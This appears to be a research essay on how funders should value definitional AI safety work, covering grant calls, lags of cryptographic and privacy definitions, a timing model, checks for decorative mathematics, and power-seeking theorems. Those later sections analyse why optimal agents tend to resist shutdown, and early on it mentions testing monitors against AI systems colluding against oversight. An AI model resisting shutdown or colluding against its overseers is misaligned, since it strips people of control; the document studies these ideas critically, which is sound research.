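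AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026 but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, so theorists who missed the first round can't count on another. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

Coefficient Giving's call for technical safety research favours experiments. The funder wants new ways to find inputs that make an AI agent competently pursue something its developers tried to prevent, and tests of whether monitoring would stop AI systems that worked together against human oversight. Applicants need some working notion of goal-directed behaviour to do either, but the funding is mainly for the experiment.

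Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, asks for definitions much more directly. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), it invites researchers to say what it means "in decision-relevant terms" for a system to be misaligned, and to measure how misaligned it is. It provisionally defines a system's goal as whatever the system reliably steers towards in different contexts, including under pressure, and asks when "goal" is the right concept for predicting behaviour. It also calls for safety tests that measure the property they claim to measure, predict what happens in real use, and remain informative when developers train systems to pass them.

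This is close to the prediction route that Rice and Manheim described, applied to current systems. It is also a better way to fund definitional work than a general call for foundational theory, because finding that a concept is useless also counts as an answer. A researcher might show, for example, that "goal" predicts nothing beyond what a simpler description does.

*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call for research, sets a stricter limit. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA issued it in 2026 to study the risks when many AI agents, working for different people, interact. It offers grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for more ambitious projects, lasting one or two years. Schmidt Sciences normally pays such awards one year at a time and makes each further payment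 depend on progress, though it can pay in advance where universities need the money to hire.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes purely conceptual or philosophical work that lacks technical elements or a plausible path to implementation. It also excludes toy systems, including classical games, unless the applicants have a credible method for extending the results to realistic AI agents. Sahbane and colleagues' war game, submitted alone, would probably be excluded as a toy system. A project that started with the war game and then tested the definition on groups of language-model agents might qualify.

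The funders may still value the conceptual work they exclude, since a call has to have limits and the foundation says that other channels already cover some of the excluded topics. But an applicant whose only product would be a definition has few obvious sources of funding. By Karnofsky's reasoning, this neglect should attract a philanthropist who can tolerate failure, because a grant is more likely to make a difference where nobody else will pay. He also warned that a funder who looks for projects others have refused may end up with the ones they refused for good reasons. Before funding an excluded project, a funder should find out whether others refused it because its path to practical use was long or because the applicant couldn't describe one.

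## How long definitions take to pay off, and how much time there may be

A grant's payoff horizon is the time between funding the research and the first use that makes a practical difference. In AI safety, a late definition may be worth nothing, so this delay matters as much as the chance of success. Semantic security and differential privacy, two definitions from theoretical computer science, went from a paper to everyday use, and their histories give a first idea of how long that takes.

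### Semantic security

In the 1970s cryptographers invented public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient publishes, but only the recipient can decrypt it. They built it from trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Roughly speaking, people called a scheme secure if nobody could find a way to recover the message.

In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) explained why this was too weak. A function might be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences. It might also protect the message as a whole but reveal part of it. In telephone poker, for example, an opponent who learns the suit of a hidden card has ruined the game, and Richard Lipton had already found a leak of this kind in a published scheme. A simpler problem is that if a scheme always encrypts a message the same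 way, an eavesdropper who expects "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches.

Their definition, now called semantic security, requires that an eavesdropper can't feasibly work out anything about a message from its encrypted form that she couldn't have worked out without it. If 70 per cent of a broker's messages are orders to sell, someone who always guesses "sell" will be right 70 per cent of the time. Seeing the encrypted message must not let anyone with realistic computing power do noticeably better, and the same must hold for every other question about the message.

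Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme that meets the definition. It encrypts one bit at a time, choosing at random among many codes for each bit. In a toy version based on the number 15, the sender encodes a 1 as 1 or 4, which are remainders a square number can leave when divided by 15, and a 0 as 2 or 8, which are not. Anyone who knows that 15 is 3 × 5 can tell the codes apart, because 2 and 8 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and squares never do. With a number hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell them apart without the factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who broke their scheme would also have solved this problem in number theory.

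Cryptographers could not have proved anything like this about the informal sense of "secure". *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) dates the field's first definitions to Goldwasser and Micali's work in 1982. Before then, people trusted a scheme only because clever attackers had failed to break it. The definition also saved designers from listing every fact that a message should hide. The facts that would do harm if revealed differ between applications, and the definition covers them all (Weizmann Institute, *What is a secure encryption system?*).

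Practical use came much later. In 2004, Rogaway wrote that this style of work had come to have a large impact on practice "in recent years". His two examples were HMAC, which web browsers use to check that nobody has altered a message, and the principle that public-key encryption must involve randomness. Only the second comes directly from semantic security. His account suggests a lag of 15 to 20 years, though he gives no exact date.

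Rogaway blames some of the gap between theory and practice on the form of the early definitions. They were asymptotic, meaning they described what happens as keys grow without limit, so engineers could not use them to choose a key length. Theorists designed inefficient schemes, practitioners ignored them, and the two groups went to different conferences. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare then popularised "concrete security", which gives each attack a score. For a generator of random-looking bits, the score is how much more often the attacker answers "generated" when the bits come from the generator than when they are truly random. A score of 0.9 means the generator is useless, while 2^−40, about one in a trillion, is harmless.

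Logical induction has a similar weakness, since it guarantees good probabilities only in the long run. If cryptography is a guide, someone will have to do a second round of definitional work before engineers can use logical induction, and a funder should count those years in the lag.

### Differential privacy

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone with enough statistics about a database can reconstruct the individual records in it. For example, if tables give three residents of a block a mean age of 30, a median age of 30 and a maximum age of 50, the youngest must be 10. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three other cryptographers responded with the definition that became known as differential privacy. In *Differential Perspectives* (2026), boyd and Sarathy trace how the definition came to be used in the US census.

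The definition applies to a procedure M that adds random noise to statistics before anyone publishes them. The procedure is differentially private, with privacy loss ε, if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. Losses from separate releases add up, so ten such releases have a total loss of at most 1, and the combined results can be at most about 2.7 times as likely. A statistical agency can therefore set a total privacy budget and divide it among its tables.

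The US Census Bureau had no such way to add up the risk from the billions of statistics it publishes. To protect privacy, it had left out some tables, rounded figures and, since 1990, swapped unusual households between nearby areas. It could not reveal the details of the swapping without weakening the protection, so outsiders could not tell how much it had distorted the data. With differential privacy, as Data & Society (2019) explains, the Bureau's staff can assess disclosure risk mathematically. They can also publish the method, because the protection does not depend on keeping it secret.

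The first use came quickly, in 2008, when the Bureau released OnTheMap, a tool that let people explore employment data it had not previously published. But the 2010 census was too close for a new system, so the Bureau reused its old methods even though its leaders worried that the tables might be vulnerable. It later attacked its own 2010 tables and identified as many as 17 per cent of the population, about 52 million people. In 2018 it announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census, and has since published redistricting data produced that way.

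That makes two years from the definition to a first product and 14 to the census. Much of the longer lag had non-mathematical causes. The census happens every ten years, so a team that misses one must wait for the next. The Bureau also had to design a system, because differential privacy is a way of measuring protection and, as *Differential Privacy for the 2020 Census* stresses, not a single method that an agency can install.

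The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Disclosure Avoidance* describes the framework as the only solution that meets the threat while keeping the data as useful as possible. But many users were dismayed to learn that the Bureau altered its counts at all, although it had been doing so for decades, and some went to court. Alabama's case ended in September 2021, but the same lawyers later filed another. boyd and Sarathy argue that people had trusted the census partly because they did not see its uncertainties, and that better communication alone would not restore that trust. An exact definition can make a trade-off visible without settling it, so developers who adopt an exact definition of deception may face similar arguments about how much of it to tolerate.

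### Definitions that nobody used

These two cases suggest a lag of about 15 years, but both are famous successes. Semantic security helped win its inventors the 2012 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Looking only at successes leaves out definitions that engineers never use and those that will take 40 years to be used.

The second problem can make the lag look much shorter than it is. Suppose that researchers published 100 definitions 20 years ago, that all of them will eventually be useful, and that the wait averages 30 years. If the waits follow the exponential distribution described below, about 49 of the definitions will have become useful by now, after an average of only 9 years. Someone who studied just those 49 would estimate the lag at less than a third of its true length.

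Patent citations give a broader picture than a few famous cases. Across 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles, 80 per cent of articles cited at least once link forward to a later patent, directly or through other articles. Linked articles and patents are typically two to four citations apart. If each citation step took four years, the lag would be 8 to 16 years. A mathematical definition probably falls towards the long end of that range, because other researchers usually have to build on it before an inventor can.

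The 80 per cent figure is not an estimate of the success rate, though. It leaves out articles that nobody cited, and a chain of citations does not show that the inventor needed the first article in it. For example, a patent might cite a paper on algorithms that mentions a definition only in its introduction.

*Differential Privacy* (2022) counts more than 200 less famous variants and extensions of differential privacy. A variant takes researchers far less work than a new idea, so counting each one as a separate attempt at a useful definition may make the success rate look lower than it is. Rogaway also regards it as a good sign when people can elaborate a definition in many ways without losing its central idea. The safest approach for a funder is to estimate the chance that a definition will ever be useful separately from the chance that it will arrive in time, and then multiply the two.

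### A model of arriving in time

Let L be the average number of years until a definition is ready for use, assuming it is useful at all, and T the average number of years until people need it. Suppose the two waits are independent and follow exponential distributions, which means that the chance of the event in the next year is the same however long people have already waited. The yearly rates are then 1/L and 1/T, and the chance that the definition comes first is its share of the total rate:

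Chance of being in time = (1/L) / (1/L + 1/T) = T / (T + L)

If a definition takes 15 years to pay off and the need for it arises in 5 years on average, the chance that it pays off in time is 5/20, or 25 per cent. If the lag were half as long, the chance would be 40 per cent.

| Average time until needed (T) | L = 15 years | L = 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12% | 21% |
| 5 years | 25% | 40% |
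| 10 years | 40% | 57% |
| 25 years | 63% | 77% |
| 50 years | 77% | 87% |

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work differ by decades, so a funder can find a credible forecast to support almost any row in the table. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not. In this model, the median wait is about 0.69 of the average wait, T. Counting from late 2026, a T of 5 years therefore corresponds to a median forecast of early 2030, and a T of 25 years to one of early 2044. The chance of being in time is 2.5 times higher under the second forecast than under the first. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors likewise doubted that MIRI's work would help if AI came soon.

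A funder who cannot choose between the two forecasts should average the chances of success under each. If the forecasts are equally likely, the chance is (25 + 62.5) / 2, or about 44 per cent. Putting the average T of 15 years into the formula would give 50 per cent, which is too high. About 71 per cent of the successes would come in the slower world, so funding a slow definition is largely a bet that there will be time to use it. Halving the lag helps more in the faster world, multiplying the chance of success by 1.6 when T is 5 years and by 1.23 when T is 25.

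Dewey's 10 per cent estimate assumed that HRAD had already matured. The model fills part of that gap by estimating the chance that it matures in time. With a lag of 15 years, the chance that HRAD both matures in time and helps is about 2.5 per cent when T is 5 years, and about 6 per cent when T is 25. A single grant accounts for only a small part of that chance. A grant that shortened the lag from 15 years to 14 would raise the chance of maturing in time from 25 to 26.3 per cent when T is 5, and from 62.5 to 64.1 per cent when T is 25.

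When time is short, the exponential distribution overstates the chance that slow research will pay off in time, because it allows a definition to become useful the day after the grant. If every definition instead needs at least five years of further work, followed by an uncertain wait that averages ten, the average lag is still 15 years. But the chance of being in time falls from 25 to 12 per cent when T is 5 years, and only from 63 to 58 per cent when T is 25.

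It is also doubtful that the lag and T are independent. Rapid progress in AI would mean definitions are needed sooner, but it might speed up the research too. If the lag is 7.5 years in the faster world and 15 in the slower one, the average chance that the work pays off in time rises from 44 to 51 per cent. An approaching danger can also speed up adoption, as the Census Bureau's successful attack on its own tables did. But fast progress could also produce AI systems so different from today's that a half-finished definition no longer fits them. And if Wei Dai is right that better theories of reasoning help people build powerful AI sooner, successful research would itself shorten T.

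Some definitions have no single deadline. Developers could use a good test for deception today, so each year of delay reduces its value, but a test that arrives in ten years may still be useful. The formula is much better suited to a theory meant to guide the design of one decisive generation of AI systems.

### Whether AI mathematics shortens the wait

AI systems that prove theorems could plausibly cut L, but only by shortening the time spent on proofs. Goldwasser and Micali's paper already contained a definition, a scheme and a proof. Researchers spent the following decades making the ideas efficient and persuading practitioners to care. Dwork and her colleagues had their definition in 2006, and a faster theorem prover would not have got it into the 2010 census. If proofs took three of the 15 years and AI eliminated that time, the chance of being in time with a T of 5 years would rise only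 from 25 to 29 per cent.

There is quite strong evidence that AI can help with engineering too. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The testers estimated that this would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She also points to HACMS, an American defence programme that used mathematically verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attempts to break in, but the effort of proving software correct has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. If AI takes over that effort, engineers could apply an exact definition to much larger systems.

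If proofs became easy to produce, good definitions would be scarcer by comparison. Ammann cites a 2025 *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues on formal reasoning at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems come with their terms already defined, whereas a safety researcher has to decide what to prove. Even if an AI system proved that a model never deceives anyone in Ward's sense, the model could still conceal a danger from its users, because Ward's definition excludes concealment that leaves people ignorant but not mistaken. Further proofs would not reveal that the users had wanted a broader definition. Ammann says more generally that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to examine those most carefully.

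But AI may also become good at writing definitions. It could propose dozens of versions and search for cases that each one handles badly, much as philosophers did by hand for "deceive". Part of ARIA's programme aims to build tools like this, to help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Choosing among the candidates would then be the scarce skill. AI might speed that up less if, as Rogaway thinks, definitions are "best evaluated retrospectively", by how many people and papers have used them. People would also need a reason to trust a definition of deception written by an AI that might be deceptive.

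The prospect of better tools gives a funder an argument for waiting. Suppose that in three years AI will halve the remaining lag from 15 years to 7.5. A funder can start the research now or hold the money until then:

| Choice | T = 5 years | T = 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, if AI never helps | 25% | 63% |
| Wait three years, then start with the shorter lag | 22% | 68% |
| Start now, and use AI once it helps | 32% | 73% |

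Starting now gives the best odds in both scenarios, because researchers already at work can also adopt the new tools. The case for waiting is therefore about cost. If the same research will cost half as much in three years, the funder could pay for twice as many projects, which would outweigh the lower odds of each. That is a good reason to postpone work that is mostly long proofs, but a much weaker reason to postpone deciding what a definition should cover, especially if only a few people can do this well and they would leave the field without funding.

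### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA had to make this kind of decision in autumn 2025. Its Safeguarded AI programme, under way since mid-2024, set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Technical Area 1 would build the mathematical tools, Technical Area 2 would develop specialised AI systems to use them, and Technical Area 3 would apply the results.

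In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the change. For a year, each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR agreed with his impression. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the specialised systems were meant to have. When applications for the second phase of Technical Area 2 were about to close, he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

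ARIA kept the toolkit and made it more ambitious. The original plan had concentrated on systems that control physical equipment, but Dalrymple wanted the tools to also cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal knowledge. As a first demonstration, he favoured a mathematically verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control rely on. He turned to such uses because the programme had to make a difference sooner if AI was going to change society sooner, and because people get feedback faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would let people supervise AI systems as they took on longer research tasks.

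In the model's terms, ARIA responded to a shorter T by choosing applications with a shorter L. It also stopped funding something that others were likely to supply anyway. The second decision depends on a forecast about AI companies. METR's measurements support that forecast only indirectly, because they concern software development, but the AI abilities that Ammann cites from 2026 make it look reasonable.

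Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the 2026 thesis that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to Technical Area 1, cancelled the old Technical Area 2 and widened the applications to include pure cybersecurity projects. She also gives a political reason that Dalrymple did not mention in the interview. The original plan was made in the hope of an international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

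Only a fraction of the £18 million for Technical Area 1 is for definitional research, so the total doesn't show how much ARIA values definitions. The area has four parts: theory, software infrastructure, ways for people and AI to work together, and social questions such as whose preferences a safety requirement should reflect. The theory part comes closest to definitional research. Its researchers are trying to define a common mathematical language for describing systems as different as computer programs, power grids and neural networks. They also want engineers to be able to use it to state exact safety requirements, such as a limit on how much a system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

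For the theory part, Ammann's precedent is Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the mathematical basis of most modern databases. The precedent is encouraging, but it is another success chosen with hindsight. The programme finishes at the end of 2027, and if it succeeds, she expects other people to build the most consequential applications afterwards. ARIA has shortened the wait for its cybersecurity work to become useful, but the theory could still take many years.

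## How to recognise formalism that does no work

A funder who may wait 15 years for a definition to become useful needs a way to tell slow research from research that will never be useful. The clearest waste of money is decorative formalism, mathematics that makes a paper look rigorous but could be removed without weakening any of its conclusions. If an applicant argues that people trust honest AI systems, writes trust as T = H × C (honesty times competence), and never uses the equation again, deleting it would not weaken the argument.

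Other mathematics supports a conclusion, but not one the funder needs. A proof that an agent with unlimited computing power always keeps its goals may be correct, and deleting it would lose a real result. But if the applicant wants to draw conclusions about language models, the proof is irrelevant until somebody shows that its result applies to them. Mathematics can also simply be early. In 1984, Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secure encryption gave engineers no way to choose a key length, but it already applied to ciphers that people could build, and other researchers later supplied the numbers. To an outsider, all three kinds look like unused mathematics.

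### Mathiness in economics and machine learning

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer used "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols as a real theory does but leaves the links between them loose. In Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts and to visible machines. Romer contrasts Solow's capital with "location", an input that Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott added to their model of production in a 2010 paper, which has no unit of measurement and cannot be observed. McGrattan and Prescott assumed that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, so Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as an extra five-year-old.

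Another of his examples is harder to spot. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll built a growth model on an assumption about existing knowledge that was hard to justify. They offered a substitute, which they called observationally equivalent, in which knowledge starts limited and new knowledge arrives very rarely. In the infinitely long run, both economies grow at the same rate. But the rarer the new knowledge, the longer the second economy takes to approach that rate, so at any date for which we could have data, it may hardly be growing at all. The reviewers of MIRI's "Inductive Coherence" raised a similar objection, because that paper also described only what happens after unlimited time.

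Romer feared that mathiness would drive out good theory, as bad used cars drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Readers who have wasted time on loose mathematics stop taking any mathematics seriously, so authors have no reason to work hard to get it right. He thought many readers had already stopped checking. A proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas needed a certain fraction to be less than 1, although a formula on the same page implied that it was greater than 1. Romer considered this an ordinary slip, but no colleague, reviewer or editor caught it before publication.

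Economists disagree about which papers are examples of mathiness. Romer cited work by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman as one example, drawing on a critique by Per Krusell and Tony Smith. Another economist replied in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that Krusell and Smith's algebra was the work detached from the real world. A funder who asks a single expert whether a paper is mathiness may therefore learn only which side of a dispute the expert is on.

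*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) borrowed Romer's term "mathiness". Jacob Steinhardt had been one of the four advisors who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Early in Zachary Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing what convinces reviewers that a paper has technical depth, not defending the practice. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the field's rapid growth has made the problem worse, because inexperienced reviewers are easier to fool and experienced ones are overworked.

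### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson tested whether readers give credit for equations they can't follow. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, thought people there were too much in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research.

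Each participant read two real abstracts and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects people looking for work. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random. The sentence referred to a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither the effects nor the symbols corresponded to anything in the abstracts.

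| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gains in the humanities and social sciences and in the "other" fields were statistically significant. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

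This evidence comes from one experiment with two abstracts. The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and only 12 per cent had a doctorate, so reviewers of a large grant may well be more careful. The added sentence also implied that the researchers had built a model, so some participants may have given credit for the extra work rather than the symbols. Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training itself causes the difference. The closest independent support he cites is a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

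Even a small effect would give applicants a strong reason to add equations. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a funder accepts the top eighth of proposals. If one applicant can gain 6.6 points by adding an equation, their chance of acceptance rises from 12.5 to about 24 per cent. When everyone does the same, nobody gains an advantage, and the funder loses a useful signal.

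Mathematicians hired as reviewers can verify a proof, but they may not know whether the theorem supports the applicant's conclusions about AI. Three other checks need much less mathematics, and a grant officer can make most of them by questioning the applicant.

### Deletion

The deletion check is to ask which conclusion would be lost if the mathematics were removed. Lipton and Steinhardt apply it to one of Steinhardt's own papers, where a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little to do with the paper's learning algorithm but might have made the work seem deeper. They also apply it to the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for adjusting a neural network during training. That paper included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, which have no misleading low points where a method can get stuck. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the paper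 was mainly about non-convex problems like this one. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but the experiments showing that Adam worked well did not depend on the theorem.

The formal definition in Sahbane and colleagues' paper on deception is much more useful. Without it, they could not have written their program for detecting deception, and the paper would not have its main results.

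Pure theory passes this check too easily, because deleting the mathematics from a paper of theorems deletes the whole paper. The funder should instead look at the conclusions that justify the grant. For logical induction, one of these was that any advanced AI will have to reason about calculations it can't finish. That is a good reason to study the subject, but it was just as convincing before anyone had proved a theorem. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, that one simple requirement is enough to produce many kinds of sensible long-run reasoning. An applicant can list each conclusion about AI on one page, in ordinary language, with the theorem it needs beside it. If most of the conclusions have no theorem beside them, the applicant is asking the funder to pay for a verbal argument.

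### Vacuity

A definition is vacuous if it excludes nothing. The best-known example in AI safety is the definition of an agent as something that maximises a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is.

The idea comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. People who break the axioms can lose money for nothing. For example, someone who will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana can end up with the same fruit and three pence less. A highly capable AI should avoid such losses, so many people concluded that it would be a utility maximiser, with goals it would pursue relentlessly.

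In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion has no content unless somebody restricts what the utility function can be about. His construction works for any agent whatever:

1. Write down the agent's policy, which is the action it takes after every possible history of events.
2. Let U(h, a) be 1 if action a is what the policy prescribes after history h, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up U over time. The agent scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score.
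4. Any other policy scores 0 whenever it departs from this one, so its total is lower.

An agent maximises a utility function U that gives one point for each action matching the agent's own policy. (If departing from the policy could make the agent last longer and collect more points, U must also give no points after the first departure.) Suppose a random number generator drives a robot's motors, and the robot twitches left, right and right. Under the utility function built from those movements, it scores 3, while a robot that twitched left, left and right would score 2. The first robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, and so is a rock, under a utility function that rewards staying still.

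The fruit trader can also be described as maximising a utility function. If utility can depend on the whole history, swapping an apple for a cherry on Monday is different from doing so on Tuesday, and the trader may simply like histories with a lot of swapping. No sequence of choices can rule this out. So "maximises a utility function" cannot by itself define an agent or show that an AI is dangerous.

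Some defenders reply that the theorem is useful for reasoning about something that already has goals, and was never meant to identify agents. If a chooser ranks ten outcomes consistently, ten numbers can replace 45 pairwise choices, and the same numbers can be used to rank every gamble among the outcomes. This is a fair defence of utility functions as a notation, but those who make it concede that the definition of an agent has to come from somewhere else.

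A stronger reply is to restrict the utility function to outcomes, such as how much fruit and money the trader ends up with. The definition then excludes a lot of behaviour. For example, nobody who cares only about fruit and money would pay three pence to end up with the fruit they started with. We have some reason to expect real AI systems to fit this restriction, because developers usually train them by rewarding results, and a system that wastes effort going in circles gets worse results. Shah accepts arguments of this kind, but says they depend on facts about how people build AI, which don't follow from any theorem about consistent choice.

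Katja Grace (2021) also thinks the theorem still has some force. A real creature has preferences and beliefs, and if it wants fruit and money, it loses something it wants by going round in circles. It then has a reason to become more consistent, even if an observer could invent a strange utility function that fits its behaviour. This is plausible for an AI that already has preferences about outcomes, but it doesn't help anyone discover whether a given AI has them.

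Requiring the utility function to be simple can also restore content. Shah's utility function is as long as the policy it imitates, because it only lists what the agent does. If a short description such as "reach the charger by the quickest route" predicts thousands of a robot's movements, the robot resembles an agent in a way that the twitching robot doesn't. Several proposed measures of goal-directedness build on this idea.

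A funder can check a formal definition by asking the applicant to name a system that it excludes, preferably one that some people would have expected it to include. Ward's definition of deception passes this check because it excludes a model that sincerely repeats a misconception.

### Sensitivity

An applicant's conclusions may depend on an arbitrary choice of definition. Funders can test for this by substituting a reasonable alternative and checking which conclusions still hold.

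The weak signaller in Sahbane and colleagues' war game has no belief about its own strength. It counts as deceptive only because their definition, like Carson's, doesn't require a deceiver to believe that the statement is false. Many philosophers prefer a stricter definition that does require this belief. Under that definition the signaller isn't deceptive, and a program that blocked only deceptive policies wouldn't block it.

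This shows that the verdict depends on one clause that researchers still dispute, and a funder should want applicants to find such clauses themselves. It doesn't show that Sahbane and colleagues chose badly, and anyone who wants to protect the target will probably prefer their version.

Semantic security does very well on this check. Goldwasser and Micali also considered a requirement that looks quite different: an eavesdropper can't find two messages whose encrypted forms she can tell apart. They proved that any scheme meeting this requirement is semantically secure, and later theorists proved the converse under suitable formal definitions. When two natural definitions of an idea turn out to be equivalent, they probably reflect the idea and not an accident of wording.

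Someone other than the applicant should propose the alternative definition, because applicants can easily choose a weak one that makes their own look robust. A critic who has published on the same concept will usually have one ready.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many AI safety researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Others think this fear comes from imagining machines to be like people. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their theorems are a good test case because the proofs are substantive but the theorems' relevance is still disputed.

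They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in a state s by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average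 of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues point out that these figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them reward being off, the off state has the most power. To avoid choosing which ones to average, they take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. In one of their small examples, the agent can end up in four states, including off. If the rewards for these states are 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 possible arrangements, and the off state gets the 4 in six of them. An agent that maximises long-run average reward therefore avoids being off in the other 18, or three-quarters.

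The original theorems guaranteed at least half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli proved the three-quarters figure for this example and showed that having more places to go can strengthen the tendency. They suggest that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one in a million reward functions.

These results pass the deletion check, since nobody could have got the proportions from the informal argument. They aren't vacuous, because they allow for reward functions under which being off is best. They do less well on sensitivity. Suppose the agent reaches the three other places by pressing one of three buttons, which have no effect when it is off. If rewards depend on where the agent ends up, being off is one outcome in four. If they depend on the full record of buttons pressed, the agent is off in three records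 and on in three, and the share of reward arrangements that favour staying on falls from three-quarters to a half. Most people will prefer the first description, because it would be odd to reward an AI for pressing buttons that do nothing. But the theorem then depends on the premise that the AI's goals are about outcomes, which is the same premise that utility maximisation needed.

The dispute about relevance is more serious. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) says that a growing number of theorists have offered theorems like these as formal proof that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs much more than the claim that power would help with many goals. AI systems would also have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even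 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Thorstad's bank example exposes a real gap. An optimal policy for a single reward function does whatever scores best, so it will pursue anything useful enough. An agent with several goals may stop well short of that. Under the theorems, merely staying switched on also counts as seeking power, though it is very far from taking over the world. Thorstad's evidence that real systems have suitable scruples is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, but a model's answers in conversation may not predict what it does when carrying out a task.

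Counting reward functions leaves another gap, because developers don't pick them at random. Three-quarters of the arrangements favour staying on, but developers who deliberately rewarded an AI for accepting shutdown would be choosing from the remaining quarter. The theorems suggest that developers who ignore the problem are likely to get an agent that resists shutdown, but they don't give the probability that real developers will get one.

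Alexander Turner and colleagues did not claim to have closed these gaps. They expected future work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the policies that AI systems actually learn, and they cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner later came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about making AI safe, and thought the original paper had encouraged readers to confuse the reward used in training with the goal of the trained system. His *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the two generally differ, because reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it and the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. He limits the argument to training methods that reinforce successful actions without planning ahead. Systems such as AlphaZero, which searches through future moves in board games, are closer to the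 agents in the theorems.

Turner still values the mathematics, and prefers the 2022 version because it doesn't require agents to be optimal. It requires only that their decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its reward function or some other setting can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many imperfect agents meet this condition, including some that settle for a good enough result. The original work therefore seems early rather than irrelevant, since it clearly stated a gap that the 2022 version partly closed. It also achieved some deconfusion by showing that a tendency to keep options open can arise without human-like instincts. But more theorems of this kind can't establish what goals developers will actually instil, because that requires evidence about real systems.

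### Boole's algebra

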